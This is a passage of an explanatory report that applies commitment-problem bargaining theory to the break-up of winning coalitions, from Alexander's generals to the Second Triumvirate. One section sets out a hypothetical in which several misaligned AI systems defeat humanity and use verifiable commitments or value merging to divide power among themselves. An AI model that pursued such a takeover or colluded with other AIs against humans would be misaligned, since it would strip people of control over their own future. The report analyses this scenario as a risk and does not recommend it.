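# Why winning coalitions break up after their common enemy is defeated, and whether AI commitments would change that

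## Why allies may turn on each other after they win

Suppose two allied commanders have defeated a king. His army has scattered, his treasury and provinces are undefended, and each commander still has troops in the field. Each must decide whether to share the winnings or fight the other for all of them. History has examples of both, and political scientists have explained why sharing can fail even when both commanders would prefer it.

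A victorious coalition is two or more independent parties that have jointly defeated a common enemy, whose threat gave them a reason to cooperate. The spoils are whatever the victors can now divide, such as territory, office, treasure or resources. An outside enforcer is a third party able and willing to punish whichever partner breaks an agreement, as a court does for two companies with a contract. Victors often have no such enforcer, because they have just become the strongest powers around. They then have to rely on a self-enforcing agreement, which each party gains by keeping even without an enforcer.

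### What changes with victory

The most obvious change after a victory is that the allies no longer face a common threat. In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that people may beat a foreign enemy by a united effort, but once they have no common enemy, their interests pull them apart and they "fall again into a war amongst themselves". His remedy was an outside enforcer, a ruler or assembly strong enough to frighten everyone into keeping their agreements. A dangerous enemy partly serves the same purpose, because allies who quarrel expose themselves to attack. In *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, Phillips and Wolford (2021) found that a defeated side that stays powerful and wants revenge can hold the winners together when they would otherwise fight.

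Victory also gives the partners spoils to divide. James Davis, in *Victims of Success?*, a research report for NATO, sets out the standard argument among balance-of-power theorists. Kenneth Waltz, one of the best known, held that insecure states ask which of them will gain more, because a state that takes two-thirds of the spoils could use the extra strength to damage the state that took one-third. Davis doubts that alliances usually end this way. In the cases he examined, allies who fell out did so mainly over incompatible plans for the postwar political order.

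Allies may also turn on each other because of shifting power, a change in their relative strength that makes an earlier division of the spoils worth overturning. One partner may have lost more men in the war, or may be recovering faster. The spoils can also cause the shift, because a rich province supplies taxes and recruits. Once the enemy is defeated, a growing ally may be the only serious danger left.

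### Why wanting more does not explain a war

Two victors who both want the larger share have conflicting interests, but so do a buyer and a seller, who usually agree on a price. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that conflicting interests alone cannot explain why rational parties fight, because fighting causes losses they could avoid by agreeing.

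He illustrated this with two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let A win a fight with probability *p*, and let fighting cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A fight is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Higher costs widen that range. The result assumes that the parties can divide the prize and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake.

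One reason people who could agree still end up fighting, according to Fearon, is hidden information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate. If both of the people in his example felt certain of winning, each would value a fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Former allies may be less likely to misjudge each other's strength because they have seen each other's armies up close. Fearon notes that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, other powers generally underrated Japan, but Britain was the main exception because it had recently become Japan's ally.

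His other answer applies even when neither side is mistaken. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and nothing would stop it from doing so. Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared its growing strength, and Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack. But a stronger Russia would have had an incentive to press its advantage later, so there was little point in proposing such a promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the First World War on its own.

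### A worked example

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 and the winner gets the whole prize. They are equally strong today, but both know that tomorrow A will be stronger and would win a fight with probability 0.8. If neither fights today, they divide the prize tomorrow.

| | Value of fighting today | Value of fighting tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
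| B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |

Tomorrow A will refuse any share below 0.7, since it could do better by fighting. B can therefore keep at most 0.3, and A could push that down towards 0.1 by bargaining hard. B attacks today because doing so is worth 0.4 to it.

This is bad for A as well, which now expects 0.4 from a war it did not want. If A could bind itself today to leave B any share from 0.4 to 0.6, such as an even split, neither side would prefer war. But tomorrow A would have to choose between keeping 0.5 and fighting for 0.7. B can foresee this, however sincere A's promise is. Giving B its half today would not help either if A could take it back later. Fearon stresses that in such cases the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

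Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gave a general condition for this kind of failure. Work out first what peace saves. The two sides can each secure 0.4 by fighting today, which adds up to 0.8, so peace saves 0.2 of the prize. Then work out how much the rising side's position improves. What A can secure by fighting goes from 0.4 to 0.7, a gain of 0.3. Bargaining breaks down when the gain is larger than the saving, as it is here. In symbols, with *M* for what a party can secure by force, the condition is

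*M*<sub>A</sub>(tomorrow) − *M*<sub>A</sub>(today) > 1 − [*M*<sub>A</sub>(today) + *M*<sub>B</sub>(today)].

Powell's own version covers many periods and gives slightly less weight to later gains. He showed that the same condition underlies published models of coups and civil wars, so the parties need not be states. It can therefore apply to victors such as Roman commanders or Spanish conquistadors, who had no state of their own.

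Either outside enforcement or a smaller shift in power could keep the peace. An enforcer could hold A to an even split with any penalty above 0.2, the amount A would gain by breaking its word. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.65, fighting tomorrow would be worth 0.55 to A, and a deal that left B with 0.42 would be self-enforcing. A rising partner may therefore have reason to limit its own growth. States that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make matching gains, and Fearon reads this diplomatic custom as such a limit, which gave those rivals less reason to attack.

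Now suppose the common enemy is still fighting and would exploit any quarrel, so that A and B would each lose 0.3 by fighting each other instead of 0.1. An attack today is then worth only 0.2 to B. A fight tomorrow would be worth 0.5 to A, so B could keep as much as half, and A's rise need not lead to war. Once the partners defeat the enemy, the loss from fighting each other drops back to 0.1, and the same rise in A's power does lead to war.

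### Other ways for a promise to fail

The chance to attack by surprise can create a commitment problem even between partners whose relative strength is not otherwise changing. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Long acquaintance does not help, because the one who trusts wrongly may be killed before he can retaliate. Suppose that fighting costs each side 0.1 of what they are dividing, and that striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65. Each partner would then need a share of more than 0.55 to resist the temptation, and they cannot both have that. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, since a partner who holds back hands the advantage to the other. Fearon doubts that the temptation is often strong enough to cause a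 war by itself. He thinks it more often narrows the range of workable deals and makes other disputes harder to settle.

Some spoils look impossible to share, such as a throne that two generals both want. Fearon accepted that such a prize could in principle make war rational, but he thought rivals could usually avoid war through side payments or by taking turns. Powell argued that the real difficulty is commitment. Two equal rivals for a throne could toss a coin, which would give each the same chance of winning as a war would, without the damage. In the numbers above, the toss is worth 0.5 to each and the war 0.4. But the loser of the toss would still have an army and could fight anyway, so the agreement needs someone to enforce it.

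Land raises a further problem when it is a source of strength. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights, high ground between Israel and Syria whose transfer could greatly change each side's military prospects. A party might accept one concession if it could be sure that the other side would not use its new position to demand more. In later work, which Powell summarises, Fearon found that this problem does not lead to war if land can change hands in small enough pieces. The weaker side gives way a little at a time and never finds it worthwhile to fight. War becomes possible when even the smallest practical transfer, such as a fortress or a mountain pass, sharply changes each side's chances of winning.

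Alex Weisiger, in *Logics of War* (2013), found that wars caused by a commitment problem are unusually long and deadly. When two sides have misjudged each other's strength, fighting corrects the mistake and brings their demands closer together, but it does not remove a fear of decline. The declining side usually fights on until it either loses or wins the unusually large victory needed to prevent the other's rise.

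### The question about AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A human defeat is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems hold power that humans can no longer take back. It resembles the severe cases of "loss of control" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), where one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. One argument for taking it seriously comes from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that power is useful for almost any goal, so misaligned AIs would try to take it from humans whatever their goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this argument. There might well be several misaligned AIs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global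 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for scenarios with one AI system or many. Companies train their models separately, so if training goes wrong at more than one of them, the resulting AIs may have different goals. Those AIs could still have humanity as a common enemy. After a human defeat, they would be a victorious coalition with a great deal to divide, and there might be no outside party to enforce agreements between them.

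Some writers expect such AIs to be able to make promises that humans cannot. Robert Jervis, in a passage that Davis quotes, wrote that human leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". They change their minds, and they lose office. An AI is a program, so another AI might be able to inspect it and check in advance that it will keep a promise. Such a promise is called a verifiable commitment. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that secure hardware and cryptography might help with commitment problems. They had beneficial cooperation in mind, but they also warned that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude others. A more drastic proposal is value merging, which replaces several agents with one successor that pursues a weighted combination of their goals. In the worked example, either method would have to let A show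 B in advance that B will still have an acceptable share later. If A could do that, B would have no reason to attack.

Nobody can observe a coalition of victorious AIs, so much of the evidence has to come from human ones. This report uses six with records good enough to follow them from the alliance to what came after it: Alexander's generals, the Second Triumvirate in Rome, Pizarro and Almagro in Peru, the Balkan League, the Allies of the Second World War and the victors over Napoleon. Five of the six broke up, but that proportion is too high to be typical, because spectacular break-ups attract historians. Davis complains that scholars of international relations came to take the collapse of winning alliances for granted, with little research to support it. Phillips and Wolford found a lower proportion, with at least two members later fighting each other in twelve of the twenty-six war-winning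 coalitions since 1815.

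## Alexander's generals, 323–281 BC

Alexander the Great, king of Macedonia, conquered the Persian empire and died at Babylon in 323 BC. For the next forty years, his generals fought over his lands, which stretched from Greece to the Indus. Historians call them the Diadochi, from the Greek for "successors". They had fought Persia as Alexander's officers, not as independent partners, so its defeat was not a coalition victory. Victorious coalitions came later, when each general had his own province and troops and several of them joined forces against whichever was strongest.

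The fullest ancient account is *The Library of History* (1947 edition) by Diodorus Siculus, a Greek historian who wrote more than two centuries after the events. He drew heavily on Hieronymus of Cardia, who took part in the wars. Rolf Strootman, in *Men to Whose Rapacity Neither Sea Nor Mountain Sets a Limit* (2014), describes Hieronymus's history as favourable to Antigonus and his family, and notes that almost nothing survives from Seleucus's side. Diodorus's continuous narrative breaks off in 302. The only consecutive account of the eastern Mediterranean in the decades after 300 is a brief summary by the Roman writer Justin, according to *The Cambridge Ancient History* (Walbank, Astin and colleagues, 1984). Historians therefore know much more about the early coalitions than about the later ones.

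| General | Main base | How he died |
|---|---|---|
| Perdiccas | The royal army, as regent | Murdered by his own men, 321 or 320 |
| Antipater | Macedonia | Natural causes, 319 |
| Antigonus | Anatolia, later most of western Asia | In battle at Ipsus, 301 |
| Cassander, son of Antipater | Macedonia | Illness, about 297 |
| Ptolemy | Egypt | Natural causes, about 283 |
| Lysimachus | Thrace, later western Anatolia | In battle at Corupedium, 281 |
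| Seleucus | Babylonia, later most of Asia | Murdered by a son of Ptolemy, 281 |

### The settlement at Babylon, 323

Alexander left no heir who could rule. His half-brother Arrhidaeus was mentally impaired, and his wife Roxane was still pregnant. The immediate threat came from within the army, because the infantry and the cavalry backed different arrangements. Justin describes armed infantry rushing to the palace to cut the cavalry to pieces, while the cavalry left the city, pitched camp and threatened the infantry in return.

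The two sides agreed that Arrhidaeus would reign as Philip III, together with Roxane's unborn child if it was a boy. It was, and he became Alexander IV. Perdiccas took charge of the kings and the royal army. The other leading men became governors of provinces, with Ptolemy in Egypt, Lysimachus in Thrace, and Antipater and Craterus in Macedonia and Greece. All of them formally pledged loyalty to the two heirs (Stronk 2017, *The Period of the Diadochs*).

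The regent Perdiccas soon had the infantry's leader, Meleager, killed. According to the World History Encyclopedia, this changed the attitude of many commanders, who now saw that they could not trust a deal with him. The pledge to the heirs was also weak from the start, because neither king could give orders and whoever had custody of them could do so in their name.

### The coalition against Perdiccas

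Ptolemy was the first to challenge the regent, Perdiccas. He met Alexander's funeral procession in Syria with an army and took the body to Egypt, where its prestige helped him attract soldiers. Perdiccas, who according to Diodorus was suspicious of Ptolemy's growing power, invaded Egypt with both kings and most of the royal army. Antipater and Craterus crossed into Asia to fight Perdiccas. They planned to defeat Eumenes, the general he had left to stop them, and then ally with Ptolemy so that their combined forces could outmatch the royal army.

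Perdiccas's own men killed him before the allies had to defeat him. After he lost more than two thousand men trying to cross the Nile, about a hundred of his commanders revolted, and a group of conspirators stabbed him to death in his tent. Ptolemy came to the camp the next day with grain for the hungry army. Diodorus writes that Ptolemy could have become guardian of the kings but gave the post to two other officers out of gratitude. Ptolemy may also have been cautious, since the post had just made Perdiccas a common enemy.

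The victors met at Triparadisus in Syria, where the soldiers elected Antipater as guardian with full power. Walbank and colleagues date both the meeting and Perdiccas's death to 321, while the ancient-history website Livius dates them to 320. Antipater divided the provinces again. Seleucus received Babylonia, and the officer Antigenes received Susiana, in south-western Iran, because he had led the attack on Perdiccas. Ptolemy kept Egypt because nobody could remove him. Diodorus says Ptolemy seemed to hold it "as if it were a prize of war", which suggests he no longer saw himself as a governor the kings could dismiss.

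Antigonus received the royal army, with orders to finish off Eumenes and the rest of Perdiccas's party. Antipater made his son Cassander second-in-command so that Antigonus could not pursue his own ambitions unobserved. According to the 1947 edition's editor, Antipater later came to believe his suspicions were unfounded. Antipater left Antigonus a large part of the troops he had brought from Europe and went home, probably with Cassander.

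Ptolemy broke the settlement first. He wanted Syria and Phoenicia because an enemy could use them as a base against Egypt, so he sent an army that captured their governor. Livius's *Diodorus on Antigonus' siege of Tyre* dates Ptolemy's capture of the city to the winter of 320/319. Antigonus defeated Eumenes in Cappadocia and took over his soldiers, provinces and revenues. According to Diodorus, no other commander in Asia now had an army that could compete with his, and he decided to stop taking orders from Antipater or the kings as soon as he felt secure. Antigonus was delighted when Antipater died in 319. He had about 60,000 infantry and 10,000 cavalry and could pay for more.

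This is a clear example of shifting power. The victors needed a general to eliminate what was left of their common enemy's party, and the army they gave him made him the next threat. Antipater promoted him despite already distrusting him, which shows how hard it was to finish the war without creating the conditions for another.

### The coalition against Antigonus and the peace of 311

Antigonus captured and killed Eumenes in the winter of 316/315 and then forced Seleucus out of Babylon. Seleucus fled to Ptolemy. The travel writer Pausanias says in *Description of Greece* that Ptolemy won over Cassander and Lysimachus by arguing that Antigonus's growing power endangered them all. The historian Appian, in a passage reproduced in Livius' *Appian on the career of Seleucus*, instead presents Seleucus as the chief instigator.

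The allies sent Antigonus a joint demand to share out his territory and money. They regarded themselves as his partners in the war on Perdiccas's party, and he had kept nearly all the gains. Antigonus refused, and the allies failed to win the war that followed (315–311). Cassander and Lysimachus came to terms with him, as History of War's *Third Diadoch War, 315-311 BC* relates, and Ptolemy hurried to join the talks because he would otherwise have faced Antigonus alone. Seleucus had recovered Babylon during the war, but the others left him out of the peace, and he fought on against Antigonus until 308. The allies had united against a strong common enemy, but they still made separate terms.

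The treaty of 311 left Cassander in command in Europe, Lysimachus in Thrace, Ptolemy in Egypt and Antigonus in Asia, and promised the Greek cities self-government. It again relied on the royal house as its guarantee. Philip III had died in 317 in a struggle within the family, so only Alexander IV remained, and Cassander was to hold his post until the boy came of age. According to Diodorus's account, reproduced in Livius' *Diodorus on the end of the Argeads* (2000), all the rulers broke the agreement, each finding a respectable excuse to increase his own power.

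### What the murder of the heirs removed

Alexander IV was due to take over the whole empire in about 305. Cassander would then lose his command, and the other generals would, in theory, become a grown king's subordinates. People in Macedonia were already saying that Cassander should release the boy from custody. Cassander ordered the boy's guard to kill him and Roxane and hide the bodies. Diodorus tells the story right after his account of the peace of 311. Gruen, in *The Coronation of the Diadochi*, dates the murder to 310, and Strootman dates it to 309.

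Diodorus adds that the murder also relieved Lysimachus, Ptolemy and even Antigonus of the danger they had feared from the king. The king was the guarantor of their agreement but also a future threat to each of them, so none of them had a reason to protect him.

The heirs had given the generals a single source of lawful title to their provinces. They had never been an outside enforcer, because an imprisoned child could not punish anyone, and loyalty to them had not prevented two large wars. But while a king lived, a province was an office that he or his guardian could grant, confirm or take away. At Triparadisus an assembly could elect a single guardian, who could reassign provinces across the empire, from Egypt to India. A general could also recognise another's hold on a province without permanently giving up his own claim to it. Once the royal line was gone, nobody had the authority to grant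 or confirm a province. Diodorus says that each ruler now treated his territory like a kingdom conquered in war and could hope to become a king.

None of the generals took the title of king for about four years. Alexander's sister Cleopatra was still alive, and several of them hoped to marry her for her claim to the empire. Antigonus had her killed in 309 or 308, and Strootman presumes he did it to keep her from marrying Ptolemy. In 306 Antigonus's son Demetrius destroyed Ptolemy's fleet off Cyprus, and Antigonus declared himself and Demetrius kings. According to the next volume of Diodorus's *Library of History* (1954), Ptolemy then took the title too, although he had just lost, and Seleucus, Lysimachus and Cassander did the same. Strootman argues that the title had no territorial limit, so each new king was in principle claiming all of Alexander's empire. If he is right, the generals had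 replaced a child who might have ruled them all, and each now claimed to rule the others.

### The second coalition and the battle of Ipsus

By 302 Demetrius had taken much of Greece and was threatening Macedonia. Cassander asked for peace, but according to Livius' *Diadochi 8*, Antigonus and Demetrius were confident of winning and demanded unconditional surrender. Cassander had nothing to gain by giving in, and he asked Lysimachus, Seleucus and Ptolemy for help. The demand also showed them what they could expect. According to a fragment of Diodorus's next book, printed in *Diodorus of Sicily*, the allies acted less from goodwill than because they were "compelled by the fears each had for himself".

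Lysimachus and Seleucus defeated Antigonus at Ipsus in Phrygia, in central Anatolia, in 301. Antigonus died in the battle, and the victors divided his territory. Lysimachus took western Anatolia, and Cassander's brother Pleistarchus received lands along its southern coast. According to Appian's *Syrian Wars*, Seleucus received inland Phrygia and Syria from the Euphrates to the sea. Ptolemy received nothing because he had taken no part in the battle, as Zielinski (2020) explains in *Plutarch z Cheronei Demetr. 32. 5–7*.

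The kings no longer had a royal house to swear loyalty to, so they used marriages to secure their alliances. Lysimachus married Ptolemy's daughter Arsinoe in about 299. Demetrius had escaped from Ipsus and still had a fleet and some coastal cities. Seleucus married one of his daughters and arranged for him to marry another of Ptolemy's. These ties soon proved to be little protection for Demetrius. Plutarch writes in his *Life of Demetrius* that Seleucus asked to buy Cilicia and, when Demetrius refused, angrily demanded Tyre and Sidon. Plutarch thought it outrageous that a man who ruled from India to the Syrian sea should harass a relative over two cities.

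### A claim postponed

The most revealing quarrel was between Seleucus and Ptolemy, old allies with no record of fighting each other. Before Ipsus, Ptolemy had occupied Coele-Syria (southern Syria, including Palestine). When Seleucus marched in to claim it as his share, he found Ptolemy's troops in the cities.

In Diodorus's account, Ptolemy complained that Seleucus, his friend, had accepted a district Ptolemy already controlled, and that the kings had given him none of the conquered land although he had been their partner in the war. Seleucus replied that it was only fair for those who had won on the battlefield to dispose of the spoils. He said that for friendship's sake he would not interfere for the present, but would consider later "how best to deal with friends who chose to encroach".

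Ptolemy based his claim to Syria on his membership of the alliance and his possession of the territory, while Seleucus based his on having done the fighting. The allies had made some agreement about Syria beforehand, but scholars dispute its terms. According to *The Seleucid Empire*, an older history, the kings disagreed over whether Ptolemy's absence had cancelled his share. No outside enforcer could settle the question, and the alliance had lost its purpose when Antigonus died.

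*The Seleucid Empire* says Seleucus did not fight Ptolemy for the region out of decency, since he owed his rise to Ptolemy, who had sheltered him when Antigonus drove him out. Livius says the treasure Alexander had seized in Persia was running out and Seleucus could not afford another war. Both reasons may be true. Seleucus's exact words are less certain than what followed, because they come from a late collection of excerpts and sound polished. As he had described, he left Ptolemy in possession but never gave up his claim, and their descendants fought over the region for generations.

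### From Ipsus to Corupedium

Demetrius recovered enough to seize Macedonia in 294, a few years after Cassander's death. When he began to raise a huge army to win back his father's lands, Lysimachus, Seleucus and Ptolemy combined against him, joined by Pyrrhus, king of Epirus in north-western Greece. In about 288 Lysimachus and Pyrrhus drove him out of Macedonia and divided it between them. Strootman quotes a passage in which Plutarch doubted that such men could ever be content with what they had, and wrote that they used the words war and peace "like current coins", using whichever suited them. Within about three years Lysimachus had pushed Pyrrhus out and taken the whole country.

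Lysimachus now held Macedonia, Thrace and most of Anatolia, and Seleucus was the only king in Asia who could match him. They had won at Ipsus together, but each was now the other's most dangerous rival. The marriages meant to tie the dynasties together triggered the war. Lysimachus put his eldest son, Agathocles, to death. Some ancient writers say that Arsinoe, who had sons of her own, urged him to do it. Agathocles's widow, also a daughter of Ptolemy, fled to Seleucus and asked for his help. Many of Lysimachus's supporters deserted him.

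Seleucus invaded Anatolia and killed Lysimachus in battle at Corupedium, near Sardis, in 281. Both men were over seventy. Seleucus then held most of Alexander's empire apart from Egypt and crossed into Europe to take Macedonia. He had taken in Ptolemy Ceraunus, an exiled son of Ptolemy, who now murdered him and seized Macedonia.

Victory over one dangerous rival repeatedly made one of the winners more dangerous. Antigonus gained Perdiccas's army after Perdiccas fell, and when Antigonus fell in turn, Seleucus and Lysimachus gained the lands they later fought from. Dividing the spoils more fairly might have slowed this down, but the kings still would not have known what a partner would do with his share ten years later.

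### Why three kingdoms survived

Demetrius's son Antigonus Gonatas secured Macedonia in about 276. From then on, his dynasty in Macedonia, the Ptolemies in Egypt and the Seleucids in Asia dominated the eastern Mediterranean. The Ptolemies and Seleucids lasted into the first century BC.

Historians have often credited this to a balance of power. The military historian Bret Devereaux, in *Collections*, cites these kingdoms as an example of weaker powers lining up against the strongest, until Rome overcame them all in the second century BC. Smaller states do this to avoid being absorbed by a single winner. The coalitions against Antigonus fit this description well. A formal model of three rivals, discussed with the Roman case, shows when such restraint holds.

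Strootman objects that none of the kings wanted a balance. The tradition they inherited from Assyria and Persia allowed many kings but only one overlord, and the Ptolemies and Seleucids both kept claiming to rule the world. He cites Frank Walbank's view that a balance existed in practice but nobody accepted it in principle. He also quotes Sheila Ager, who summarizes Walbank as saying that the Macedonian kings were pursuing expansion at sea and "just weren't very good at it".

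These views can be reconciled, because a balance of power can last without anyone wanting it. The kings kept attacking but could seldom destroy each other. Egypt was hard to invade, as Perdiccas had discovered, and Asia was too large for an Egyptian army to hold. Ptolemy III attacked the Seleucids in 246 after the murder of his sister Berenice, whom their father had married to a Seleucid king to seal a peace. He reached Babylonia and claimed to have subdued everything as far as Bactria, in modern Afghanistan, but he was back in Egypt by 241.

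Powell's condition for bargaining failure suggests a further reason. The early settlements could put an entire army or half an empire in one man's hands, which made waiting very dangerous for his former partners. Later wars were mostly over borderlands such as Coele-Syria. A king who lost such territory kept his capital, his revenues and a good chance of winning the land back, so he had less need to risk everything on an immediate war. This explanation relies partly on hindsight, since the kingdoms of Cassander and Lysimachus had also seemed solid, and both were gone by 281.

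Strootman counts nine wars between the Ptolemies and the Seleucids after Ptolemy I died. The Seleucids finally won Coele-Syria at the battle of Panium in 200 BC, about a century after Seleucus told Ptolemy I he would consider the matter later.

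## The Second Triumvirate in Rome, 43–31 BC

Alexander's generals had little to hold them to their agreements except an oath to two helpless kings. Three Roman commanders who allied in 43 BC used much stronger ties, including a law, written contracts, marriages and shared killings. The year before, a group of senators led by Brutus and Cassius had murdered the dictator Julius Caesar, and the two now held the eastern provinces. The three commanders were Mark Antony, one of Caesar's chief lieutenants, Lepidus, another of his officers, and Octavian, his twenty-year-old adopted son. Their alliance, which historians call the Second Triumvirate, outlasted several enemies and ended with Octavian as sole ruler of the Roman world.

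### How the three bound themselves

Octavian had fought against Antony earlier in 43, so both took precautions when they met to make peace. The Greek historian Appian, quoted in Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*, says they chose a small river island in northern Italy. Each brought five legions (a full legion had about 5,000 infantry), left them facing the other's, and went to the bridges to the island with 300 men. Lepidus searched the island before signalling them to cross.

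They divided the western provinces. Antony took most of Gaul, Lepidus took southern Gaul and Spain, and Octavian took Africa, Sicily and Sardinia. A law called the Lex Titia then gave the three men supreme power for five years. Octavian also married Antony's stepdaughter.

The hardest bargaining was over the proscriptions, lists of Romans whom anyone could lawfully kill. Each man wanted to include his enemies and spare his relatives. Octavian gave up the orator Cicero, who had been his ally, Antony gave up his own uncle, and Lepidus let his brother be listed. The killings probably bound the three more tightly than the law did, because each now had enemies among the victims' families and could not easily make peace with them alone. The triumvirs also sold the victims' property to raise money for the army. Plutarch, in his *Life of Antony*, adds that they seized private deposits left with the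 Vestal Virgins, the Roman priestesses to whom the triumvirs later entrusted a treaty.

### Philippi and a broken promise

Antony and Octavian defeated Brutus and Cassius in two battles at Philippi, in northern Greece, in October 42. Antony got most of the credit, since Octavian was ill and missed the first battle. The two men immediately redivided the provinces, taking Spain and southern Gaul from Lepidus, who had stayed in Italy, and leaving him Africa at most. Cassius Dio writes in Book 48 of his *Roman History* that the two now competed with each other for everything they had won together.

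Octavian and Antony put their new agreement in writing, sealed it and exchanged copies so that either could prove a breach, but nobody had the power to punish one. Octavian lent Antony two legions for the East in return for a promise of two of Antony's legions in Italy. According to the *Cambridge Ancient History* volume on this period, Antony's general Calenus never handed them over.

Octavian returned to Italy to settle the veterans of both armies on confiscated land, which made him many enemies. Antony's brother Lucius, who was consul in 41, and Antony's wife Fulvia took up the cause of the people who had lost their land. Octavian divorced Fulvia's daughter, which ended the first marriage tie between the two men.

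The veterans then tried to settle the quarrel themselves. In Dio's account, they met on the Capitol, had the agreement from Philippi read aloud and appointed themselves arbitrators. They summoned both sides to a hearing at Gabii, near Rome. Octavian was willing to attend, but Lucius and Fulvia stayed away and mocked the veterans as a senate in army boots. The veterans ruled against them and took Octavian's side. They acted as an outside enforcer but were hardly neutral, because they were waiting for Octavian to give them land.

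Octavian besieged Lucius in the city of Perusia and starved him into surrender early in 40. Lucius had at most eight legions. Another thirteen of Antony's legions stood by because their commanders did not know what Antony wanted them to do. He was in the East and had avoided giving a clear answer, perhaps so that he could benefit no matter who won.

### Brundisium and Misenum

Antony's position in the West soon became much worse. Calenus, who held Gaul for him with eleven legions, died in the summer of 40, and Octavian took over the province and its army without a fight. Antony sailed for Italy with a large fleet. He had an understanding with Sextus Pompey, the son of Caesar's rival Pompey the Great. Sextus's ships were cutting off Rome's grain. When Octavian's garrison at Brundisium, a port in south-eastern Italy, refused to let Antony in, he besieged the town.

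The soldiers stopped this from becoming a full-scale war. Delegations from both armies urged their leaders to settle, and neither leader could be sure that his men would fight. Under the Treaty of Brundisium, Octavian kept the West, including Gaul, while Antony held the East and Lepidus held Africa. Antony, whose wife Fulvia had just died, married Octavian's sister, Octavia. The treaty allowed both Antony and Octavian to recruit in Italy, but this was worth much less to Antony, who was seldom there.

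The two had agreed that Octavian would fight Sextus unless they could come to terms with him. Famine and riots in Rome forced them to negotiate, and they met him at Misenum, near Naples, in the summer of 39. They let him keep Sicily, Sardinia and Corsica and promised him the Peloponnese, all for five years. In return he lifted his blockade. They deposited the treaty with the Vestal Virgins and held banquets. According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, the guests wore hidden daggers. While Antony and Octavian were in Sextus's power, his admiral Menodorus advised him to murder them both. Sextus refused, though he faced the same temptation as Fearon's gunslingers.

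The peace lasted less than a year. Antony delayed handing over the Peloponnese, and Dio writes that he first stripped its cities of their wealth. Octavian divorced Scribonia, Sextus's relative, whom he had married to win Sextus over. Then Menodorus defected to Octavian with Sardinia, Corsica, three legions and sixty ships. Sextus demanded Menodorus back, but Octavian refused and rewarded him. In the war that followed, Sextus's fleet and a storm destroyed much of Octavian's navy.

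### The exchange at Tarentum

Antony came back to Italy with 300 ships in the spring of 37 and met Octavian near Tarentum. Octavian needed warships to fight Sextus. Antony needed Italian soldiers for a war against Parthia, the empire to the east of Roman Syria, and was finding his fleet expensive to maintain. Appian's *Civil Wars* describes how they rowed out to meet in the middle of a river, each in a small boat, and argued over whose bank to land on. Octavian then spent the night at Antony's lodgings without guards. Appian thought they kept swinging from "suspicion born of rivalry to confidence due to their mutual needs".

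After long negotiations mediated by Octavia, Antony agreed to give Octavian ships in exchange for soldiers. The three main ancient accounts differ on the terms, and one differs from the other two on what Octavian delivered.

| | From Antony | From Octavian | Octavia's separate exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appian | 120 ships, delivered at once | 20,000 legionaries, promised for later | 10 ships for 1,000 picked men |
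| Plutarch | 100 galleys | Two legions | 20 light ships for 1,000 soldiers |
| Dio | Some ships, with more promised | Heavy infantry, which Antony received | Not mentioned |

Modern historians generally follow Appian and conclude that Octavian did not keep his side of the bargain. The *Cambridge Ancient History* says of the soldiers, "They never came." *PACTS to rule ROME* (Adams 2010), a list of the triumvirs' agreements, also concludes that Antony never got them. Dio may have been thinking of the 1,000 men in Octavia's exchange. Plutarch reports that in 35 BC Octavia set out to join Antony with 2,000 picked soldiers, a tenth of the number in Appian. Oddly, though, Plutarch does not list the missing legions among the main complaints Antony later made against Octavian. Octavian probably broke his promise, but the ancient evidence does not quite prove it.

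The ships certainly reached Octavian. According to Appian, Antony left 130 of them, but only 102 sailed against Sextus because the oarsmen of the others had died over the winter. Appian says that Octavian sent the ships back to Tarentum after the war, but in Plutarch, Antony accuses him of keeping them.

Antony had given up his bargaining power by handing over his ships on the first day. Octavian then had little reason to send 20,000 men to the only person who could still challenge him. Antony might have done better to hand over the ships in batches as the soldiers arrived, but he was in a hurry to start his Parthian war. In Octavia's smaller exchange, both sides seem to have handed over what they owed. After Philippi, Octavian had delivered his legions first and received nothing, so each man had now been cheated in the same way.

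They also renewed their powers for five more years. The original term had run out at the end of 38, and probably nobody knew whether they still held office legally. To strengthen their family ties, they betrothed Octavian's small daughter to one of Antony's sons. Dio dismissed the agreements at Tarentum as pretences that neither man meant to keep. Even so, the meeting gave Octavian the ships he needed and left both men free to fight their separate wars.

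### The removal of Lepidus

Octavian's admiral Agrippa destroyed most of Sextus's fleet off Naulochus, in Sicily, in September 36. Sextus fled to Asia, where Antony's officers later executed him.

Lepidus had brought an army from Africa to help with the invasion. According to Appian, eight of Sextus's legions surrendered at Messana, and Lepidus won them over by letting them join in plundering the city. He now had twenty-two legions and claimed Sicily for himself. He also offered to exchange Sicily and Africa for the provinces his partners had taken from him after Philippi.

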